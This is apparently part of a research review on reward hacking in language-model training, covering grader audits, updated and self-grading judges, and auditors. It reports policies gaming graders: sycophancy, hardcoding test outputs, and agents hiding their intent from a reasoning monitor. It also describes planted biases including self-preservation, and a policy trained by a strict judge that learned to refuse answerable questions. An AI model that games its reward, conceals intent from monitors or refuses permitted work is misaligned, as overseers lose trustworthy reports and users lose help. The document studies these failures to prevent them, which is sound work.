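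*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) presents REFORM, a method that uses the reward model itself to guide the search for answers it scores wrongly. To find bad answers with high scores, REFORM uses a policy trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write harmful text. At each word, this policy proposes its most likely continuations. The reward model scores the text with each continuation added, and REFORM picks one by combining that score with the policy's own probabilities, which are meant to keep the text fluent. A finished answer counts as a failure if it scores higher than the good answer to the same prompt. To find good answers with low scores, REFORM searches a normally trained policy's continuations for ones that lower the score.

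Pathmanathan and Huang did this for the 5% of training comparisons they expected to influence the reward model most. They added the failures to the training data with the correct labels and trained a new reward model. On average, the new model handled padding, repetition and misspelled harmful words better, but capital letters slightly worse. Its accuracy on ordinary comparisons fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on another.

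The search needs only scores, so it could also work on a judge that grades immediately. Trying ten continuations for each of 100 words would take 1,000 gradings per answer, which would be very slow with a judge that reasons first. Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that REFORM finds examples of failure but not the reasons for them, and that it cannot find every failure.

Testing before training also gives little evidence of how often the policy in training will produce the failures it finds. The answers come from policies built for the search, and the policy in training may never write anything like them. To see which flaws a training run is exposed to, a developer could group REFORM's failures by type and count how often the starting policy produces each type. Nobody appears to have tried this yet.

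### Wrong rejections that spread to new questions

A grader can also do harm by rejecting good answers. In Yue and Vance's experiments, policies could answer a trivia question or say "I don't know". Some of the judges' mistakes spread far beyond the training questions, while others did not spread.

Exploiting the grader's mistakes about individual answers did not carry over to new questions. One artificial grader accepted a fixed but arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, it accepted 83% to 85% of the policy's wrong answers to the training questions, because the policy had memorised which ones were accepted. On new questions the grader accepted 35% to 36%, no better than chance, because the policy could not predict which wrong answers it would accept.

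Mistakes about a whole category did spread, because the policy can recognise the category in a new question. The policy's refusal rates could also differ more between categories than the judge's rejection rates. One judge rejected 84% of a policy's correct answers about the capitals of former states, and 46% of those about present-day states. After training, the policy refused to give 89% of the former-state capitals it could previously give correctly, but only 5% of the present-day ones. When the researchers prevented policies trained by strict judges from saying "I don't know", the policies gave the right capital for at least 90% of the former states they had refused, so training had not removed those answers.

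Features that don't depend on the question can spread as well. In all eight runs, policies trained with a grader that rewarded long answers gave longer answers to new questions. The single "{" is an extreme example, because the policy can submit it for any question.

Testing a judge before training gives some warning that the policy will stop answering one category of questions correctly. With judges that rejected at most two of the 12 correct answers about former states in the training questions, the policy lost no more than 12% of the former-state capitals it had known. With judges that rejected seven or more, it lost between 28% and 98%. The number of rejections therefore indicates a risk but doesn't predict how much the policy will lose. Each category needs a separate count, because the policy's overall accuracy and refusal rate can look normal while it refuses most questions in one category.

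### Theoretical limits

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a grader is completely safe to optimise. They called a grader hackable if it scores one policy higher than another while the true measure of quality scores them the other way round. They proved that when every randomised policy is allowed, a grader is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true quality does or one of the two measures rates every policy the same.

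This is a very demanding condition. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Answer | True quality | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The grader puts the answers in the right order. A policy that always writes B has a true quality of 0.6 but an average score of 0.4, while one that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 0.5 on both. The grader gives the worse policy a higher score, so the grader is hackable.

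Almost any learned grader, whether a reward model or a judge, will be hackable in this sense, but training won't necessarily go wrong. In the example, a policy that maximises the score always writes A, which is also the best answer. Skalse and colleagues describe their definition as arguably too strict, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a later paper on the same problem, calls it "clearly too restrictive". Skalse and colleagues also show that if only a finite set of policies is possible, some useful unhackable graders always exist. They advise using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then checking the policy itself before deployment.

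A low error rate in testing is not a guarantee either. Suppose a grader is right about every answer except one kind, which the starting policy writes once in 1,000 answers. A test on the policy's own answers would find an error rate of 0.1%. Suppose also that this kind of answer scores 1 point more than all the others, and that the penalty for moving away from the starting policy has a strength of β = 0.1. By the formula for the best achievable policy, training multiplies the relative probability of the flawed answer by e^(1/0.1), or about 22,000. Its share of the policy's output then rises from 0.1% to

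(0.001 × 22,026) / (0.001 × 22,026 + 0.999) ≈ 96%

A real run may stop long before this point, and the flaw may be too rare for the policy to discover in time. But the 0.1% describes the grader's accuracy on the starting policy's answers. By the end of a run that did get this far, the policy would be writing almost only the kind of answer the grader gets wrong.

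## Graders that are updated or share the policy's weights

A frozen grader keeps making the same mistakes while the policy learns to trigger them more often, so a developer may want to correct the grader during training. But each correction weakens the assurance from the original audit, because the policy then trains against a grader that nobody has examined. Whether correcting the grader is worthwhile depends on how much the corrections help and where the information behind them comes from.

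### Staleness

The usual reason for changing the grader is staleness, a reward model's loss of accuracy as the policy's answers move away from the model's training examples. Lee and colleagues offered their live judge as a remedy, and it trained a better policy than a reward model distilled from the judge did.

The judge was frozen too, so this result does not favour a changing grader. The judge was a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and not especially accurate. A model of that size agreed with people's choices between summaries 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for the largest version. If the judge's advantage came from broad training that made it less dependent on one policy's early summaries, a developer can reduce staleness by choosing a different frozen grader.

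Retraining the reward model between rounds is a more direct test of changing the grader. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated this with a gold-standard reward model in place of human annotators. Policies exploited the reward model less with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds and the exploitation never disappeared. The most reliable procedure started each round from the original policy instead of the latest one. This probably helped because it discarded any exploits the policy had learned, but it also left less room for the policy to improve. Wang and colleagues add in their survey that retraining helped only with particular choices about how to update the reward model and which data to carry over.

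### Updating the reward model at every step

*Cooper* updates its reward model much more often, after each batch of answers. The reward model has 1.5 billion parameters. It reads a mathematics problem, the correct answer and the policy's solution, and scores how likely the solution is to be correct. Each training step has two stages:

1. The policy writes 16 solutions to each problem, the reward model scores them, and GRPO updates the policy.
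2. A rule-based checker picks out a solution with the correct final answer. Another language model rewrites that solution so that it reaches a wrong answer, and the checker confirms that the new answer does not match. The reward model then trains on the pair.

The second stage uses the same penalty as ordinary preference training. If the checker accepts none of the 16 solutions, the reward model skips that problem.

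The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy on 10,000 problems. With the reward model frozen, the policy's accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark fell from 58% to below 52% around step 120, while its rewards jumped almost to the maximum. Its reported accuracy was 54.6% before training and 29.7% after. When they updated the reward model during training, rewards stayed around 0.5 and accuracy reached 58.1%. A small Llama policy also scored higher with the updated reward model (34.9%) than with the frozen one (20.7%).

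The updates relied on a rule-based checker, separate from both models, to choose correct examples. In a test of the checker, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct, but it recognised only 63% of all correct solutions. When the checker alone supplied the rewards, the Qwen policy averaged 57.5% on five benchmarks, compared with 58.0% for Cooper. Cooper is therefore good evidence that updates can prevent reward hacking when a rule can verify answers. It provides little evidence about tasks such as creative writing, where no rule could choose the correct example for each update.

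Cooper also shows that a benchmark may reveal little about a new version of a grader. The reward model scored 89.4% on a verification test before training and stayed around 89.7% throughout the updates, varying by less than half a point. A developer comparing versions on that test would have seen almost no difference between the reward model that the policy exploited and the later versions that it did not.

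It is less clear why the updates worked. A language model produced the wrong solutions by rewriting, so they may not have resembled the policy's exploits. Frequent change to the reward model may itself have helped, since a policy needs many updates in the same direction to build up an exploit. Comparing Cooper with a reward model that changed equally often but learned nothing new would separate the effect of frequent change from the effect of learning.

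### When updating is not enough

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) updated a reward model while training a text-to-video generator. The reward model is a small network that takes the generator's internal features as input. The two share most of their weights, so updating the generator also changes what the reward model measures.

With a fixed reward model and no other restraint, the videos began to blur around step 15 and collapsed by step 100. Updating the reward model delayed the failure but did not prevent it. In two such runs, the share of videos with noticeable motion rose from 68% to between 84% and 90%, then fell below 20%. The generator had learned to produce nearly still videos, which score well on frame-to-frame consistency.

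The full method, CoRe, also changes the generator's objective. It pairs each generated video with a real one for the same prompt. Once the generated video scores as high as the real one, raising its score further brings no benefit. A second term pulls the generated video's features towards those of the real video. With these changes, more than 80% of the videos still had noticeable motion at step 600.

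The reward model is updated on generated videos, real videos that people preferred, and real videos that they liked less. The last group is included because a model trained only on real and generated videos could learn to tell them apart without learning what makes a video good.

These runs were short. The slower of the two failed runs still had motion in 78% of its videos at step 400 and collapsed by step 750, so a result at step 600 doesn't establish that CoRe is stable. Exploitation may also be faster in video than in text, because a video generator can follow the reward's gradient directly through continuous values, while a language model has to find exploits by sampling words.

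### Freezing the reward model and adding an auditor

A developer can also leave the reward model frozen and train another network to catch its mistakes. The Auditor in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* learns from the exploits that the Hacker policy finds. It estimates from the reward model's internal state the probability, A, that an answer is genuinely good. When a new policy trains, the reward becomes

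gated reward = R × A^γ

where R is the reward model's score and γ controls how severely doubt reduces it. The researchers tested the Auditor on 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model gave them almost the same average score, 0.91 and 0.89. The Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With γ = 2, answers with these averages would receive gated rewards of about 0.72 and 0.04. The reward model's internal state therefore contained information about exploitation that its score left out.

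The next table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means passing tests by tricks such as writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Training method | Sycophancy | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 3.8% |
| Frozen reward model | 67.6% | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained once on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 32.3% |
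| Frozen reward model with the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% |

The researchers argue that retraining a reward model is a one-time repair that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor acts throughout training. But the Auditor is also frozen during that training, so its advantage more likely comes from reading the internal state and from having learned against a Hacker that kept adapting. The experiment retrained the reward model only once, so it does not show whether an auditor would beat repeated updates like Cooper's.

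Because both networks stay fixed, a developer can examine them together before the run. The main weakness is that the Auditor could miss an exploit unlike any that the Hacker found. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code gaming reduced it to 19.6%. Debate with a frozen judge reduces this problem because the critic keeps learning alongside the policy.

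### The cost of changing the grader

Lyu and colleagues' audit took 6,594 gradings per judge to test their 14 patterns on 471 problems. Repeating it for every version of a grader that changed at each of 300 steps would take almost 2 million gradings, about 26 times as many as the training run. Five audits during the run would take fewer than half as many gradings as the training. The developer would also have to sample the policy again for each audit, because its tendency to write each pattern changes.

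Updating the grader also makes the reward curve harder to interpret. In Cooper's frozen run, the jump in reward was a visible warning. If the grader is changing, a flat reward could mean that the policy has stopped improving or that the grader has become stricter. A developer can tell these apart by keeping a frozen copy of the first grader and using it to score a sample of each new policy's answers, even if the copy supplies no rewards.

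Updates can also preserve errors that the policy and the grader share. Suppose a developer adds the policy's highest-scoring answers to the grader's training data as good examples. Any wrong answers among them then train the grader to accept similar ones. The survey by Wang and colleagues describes policies and graders "converging on shared blind spots rather than eliminating them". More rounds of updates don't help unless some of the labels come from a source without the same errors.

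A better grader can also change how a policy cheats. The survey cites work by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected reward hacking in coding agents by reading their written reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor part of the training signal, the agents learned to write reasoning that hid their intent and kept exploiting the tests. A developer who judged the update by the number of exploits the monitor caught would have wrongly concluded that it had worked.

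### When the policy shapes the preference data

In standard preference training, the policy writes the answers that annotators compare, so it influences what the reward model learns even if the annotators are careful. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) studied what happens when an unwanted trait tends to appear in a policy's better answers. They call the result alignment tampering, though the policy need not intend anything.

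They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer prompts containing "can you" either well, using the word "AI", or poorly, without using it. GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a training pair. Only the preferred answer contained the word in 41% of the pairs, and only the rejected answer did in 0.1%.

When two answers had similar content and differed mainly in whether they used a particular word, GPT-4.1 chose the one without it 79% of the time. But the reward model trained on GPT-4.1's rankings scored the answer with the word higher in 77% of such pairs. Reinforcement learning with this reward model raised the share of answers containing the word from 19% to nearly 100%. The reward model had this bias before reinforcement learning began, so freezing it would only have preserved the bias.

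Besides the harmless word, the researchers planted nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of particular brands and a drive for self-preservation. Choosing the answers that the reward model scored highest made all nine more common.

Using a reward model from elsewhere did not fully solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four that had learned nothing from this policy, and in matched pairs all of them preferred the answer without the word. Yet the word became more common when these reward models chose the best of several answers. A simplified example shows why. Suppose half of a policy's answers are good and contain the word, and the other half are poor and do not. A grader gives 1 point for a good answer and takes off 0.2 for the word, so the answers score 0.8 and 0. If the grader picks the best of four, its choice contains the word unless all four are poor, which happens 0.5⁴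 ≈ 6% of the time. The word's share therefore rises from 50% to 94% despite the penalty.

The tests with outside reward models used only this kind of selection, so they do not show how large the effect would have been under reinforcement learning. Hahm and colleagues ran reinforcement learning in the reverse case, using the biased reward model to train two ordinary policies. The word's share rose from 10% to 21% in one policy and from 11% to 15% in the other. These much smaller increases suggest that most of the effect came from the link between the trait and quality in the policy's own answers.

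Retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers reduced the bias only after earlier policies had become almost completely biased. Over five rounds, the bias grew as quickly in the second and third as in the first, more slowly in the fourth, and little in the fifth. By then, almost all the new answers contained the word, so both answers in a typical pair had it and comparing them no longer taught the reward model to prefer it. But quality also improved more slowly in the fifth round.

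The researchers planted the link between the word and quality, and it is unknown how often such links arise in ordinary training. But even when answers containing the word were only slightly better than those without it, choosing the best of 16 raised their share from 11% to 33%. The word did not become more common when the two kinds of answer were about equally good.

### Policies that grade themselves

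A separate grader built on the same base model as the policy may inherit some of the same values from pretraining. A policy that grades itself shares all its weights with its grader. Zhou repeated the self-judging experiment on school mathematics with Gemma 3 12B instead of Qwen, in five runs that differed only in random seed.

| Run | Answers accepted, before and after | Answers correct, before and after |
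|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% → 81% | 24% → 23% |
| 2 | 66% → 86% | 24% → 23% |
| 3 | 65% → 60% | 24% → 23% |
| 4 | 65% → 82% | 24% → 25% |
| 5 | 65% → 64% | 24% → 24% |

In three of the five runs, the model accepted many more of its own answers without solving more problems. All five runs began with the same model as policy and judge, so an audit before training would have given the same result for each. The audit could have shown the risk, but not which runs would go wrong.

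A rising acceptance rate could mean that the judge had become more lenient or that the wrong answers had become more convincing. Zhou separated these explanations in the earlier Qwen experiments by having a frozen copy of the original judge grade wrong answers from before and after training. Its acceptance rate rose from 65% to 89% for the 4-billion-parameter model, from 44% to 93% for the 8-billion model, and from 60% to 89% for the 14-billion model. The wrong answers had therefore become more convincing even to a frozen judge. To learn whether self-grading makes the problem worse, researchers could train one policy against its current self and another against a frozen copy.

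Zhou's remedy is a stricter form of making the judge commit to its own answer first. The judge never sees the policy's answer, and the policy earns a reward only if the two final answers match. For the Gemma policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model produced the judge's answers. In three runs, the share of answers that earned a reward stayed almost identical to the share that were correct, and only about 0.5% of wrong answers earned one. But the policy did not get better at mathematics, and its accuracy stayed between 21% and 26%. Because the judge's answers came from Qwen, the policy was also no longer grading itself.

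The remedy did work when one Qwen model was both policy and judge, but the conditions were favourable. The model solved 93% of the problems as a judge but only about 20% as a policy, because it could write out its reasoning only when judging. The judge could therefore solve most of the problems that the policy got wrong.

The limit on false rewards depends on the judge's error rate on the problems the policy gets wrong, which can be much higher than its error rate on all problems. Suppose the judge fails on 7% of all problems, and the policy fails on those and another 3%. The judge then fails on 70% of the problems the policy gets wrong. If both tend to make the same mistake on a given problem, up to 70% of the policy's wrong answers could earn a reward. A model that grades itself with as much reasoning as it used to answer would be close to this case.

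The judge also has to be able to do the task it grades. Zhou tested this on programming problems, where a judge chose among 16 candidate programs and hidden tests checked the results. The gap between the share of chosen programs that the judge accepted and the share that passed the tests measures how much the judge overrated them. Making an 8-billion-parameter judge write its own solution first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 percentage points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the same step increased the gap from 59 to 64 points, because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong.

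### Judges from the policy's own family

A judge shows self-preference if it rates its own answers, or those of closely related models, above equally good answers from other sources. This bias would make a judge from the policy's model family a poor choice even if the judge's weights were frozen and separate from the policy's.

Zhou's results do not show that models consistently favor their own answers. Before training, the Qwen policy accepted 65% of its own wrong answers. Two larger Qwen models accepted 57% to 59% of them, and Gemma, from a different family, accepted 76%. Gemma was also more lenient than Qwen on Gemma's wrong answers, accepting 54% compared with Qwen's 35%. A Llama model accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers.

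Training against a Qwen judge may have produced answers that suited Qwen judges in particular. After training, the three Qwen models accepted 20 to 25 percentage points more of the policy's wrong answers. The increase was smaller for Gemma, whose acceptance rate had less room to rise, and smallest for Llama. In a further experiment, Llama supplied the rewards for a Qwen policy. The gap between the share of answers accepted and the share correct ended at 40 points, compared with 61 when Qwen judged itself. Both results give some support to using a judge from another family. But Llama was already the stricter judge of Qwen's answers, so its different origin may not explain the smaller gap.

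A proper test of self-preference would give each judge equally good answers from several model families. Fein and colleagues came closer to this when they tested whether reward models prefer particular models' writing styles, but their results may not apply to judges.

### Replacing frozen graders at checkpoints

A developer could combine stability with correction by keeping each grader frozen for part of a run and replacing it only after an audit. The procedure might look like this:

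1. The policy trains against a frozen grader for a set number of steps.
2. The developer collects the policy's latest answers, together with some from other models, and obtains trusted labels for them.
3. Some of the labelled answers train a candidate grader, and the rest test it.
4. The developer measures the candidate's exposure to known flaws, using the current policy's propensities, and trains a trial policy against it for a short time.
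5. The candidate replaces the old grader only if both tests go well.

Using a trial policy follows the advice of Lamparth and colleagues, because tests of the grader alone can miss a problem. The matched pairs, for example, missed a problem with Hahm and colleagues' four outside reward models.

Nobody appears to have tested this full procedure on language models. Wolf and colleagues and Hahm and colleagues tested periodic replacement, but not the audit before each replacement. The closest experiment used much simpler systems. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, screened individual training examples with a temporarily frozen evaluator. When an agent receives an unexpected reward, the method makes two copies of the agent and trains one with the new example and the other without it. A frozen snapshot of the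 agent's current reward and value estimates then scores both copies. The agent keeps the example only if learning from it does not lower the score.

In one task, an agent had to push a box upwards, but a button that gave a false bonus of 5 points gave it an incentive to push the box down. An ordinary agent learned to press the button repeatedly. The screened agent rejected the examples that led to this behaviour because the snapshot scored the resulting policy lower. In four grid-based games and three simulated robot tasks, screened agents eventually performed about as well as agents trained on the true objective.

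The method also comes with a guarantee. Let J be a policy's true performance and Ĵ the snapshot's estimate, and suppose the estimate is never wrong by more than ε. If the agent accepts an example, then

J(with) ≥ Ĵ(with) − ε ≥ Ĵ(without) − ε ≥ J(without) − 2ε

so accepting it can cost at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. The same reasoning would apply to a developer who used a frozen grader to compare trial policies trained with an old and a new reward model. The guarantee covers one decision at a time, however, and small losses could add up over many replacements. It also requires an evaluator that remains accurate on both policies, which is hard to ensure once a policy starts writing unfamiliar answers.

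Opryshko and colleagues needed starting data without any reward hacking. For the grid-based games, they got it by removing the exploitable feature, such as the button. A developer training a language model cannot remove a flaw that nobody has found, so the developer would have to rely on trusted labels to get such data.

Checkpoint timing also matters. Cooper's frozen reward model failed around step 120, so an audit at step 100 might have prevented the collapse, but one at step 200 would have been too late. If a policy has already learned to exploit its grader, Wolf and colleagues' results suggest restarting from the original policy with the new grader.
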